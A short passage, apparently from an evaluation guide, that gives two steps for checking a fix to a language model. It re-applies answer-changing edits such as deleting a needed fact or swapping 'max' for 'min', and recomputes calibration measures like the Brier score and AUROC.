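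4. Repeat the edits that should change the answer. Delete a needed fact, swap "max" for "min", or add a document with new evidence. The model should respond at least as often as it did before the remedy.
5. If the remedy changes confidence, calculate the signed gap, the Brier score and the AUROC again on the new wordings. Confidence should still fall when a needed fact is missing.
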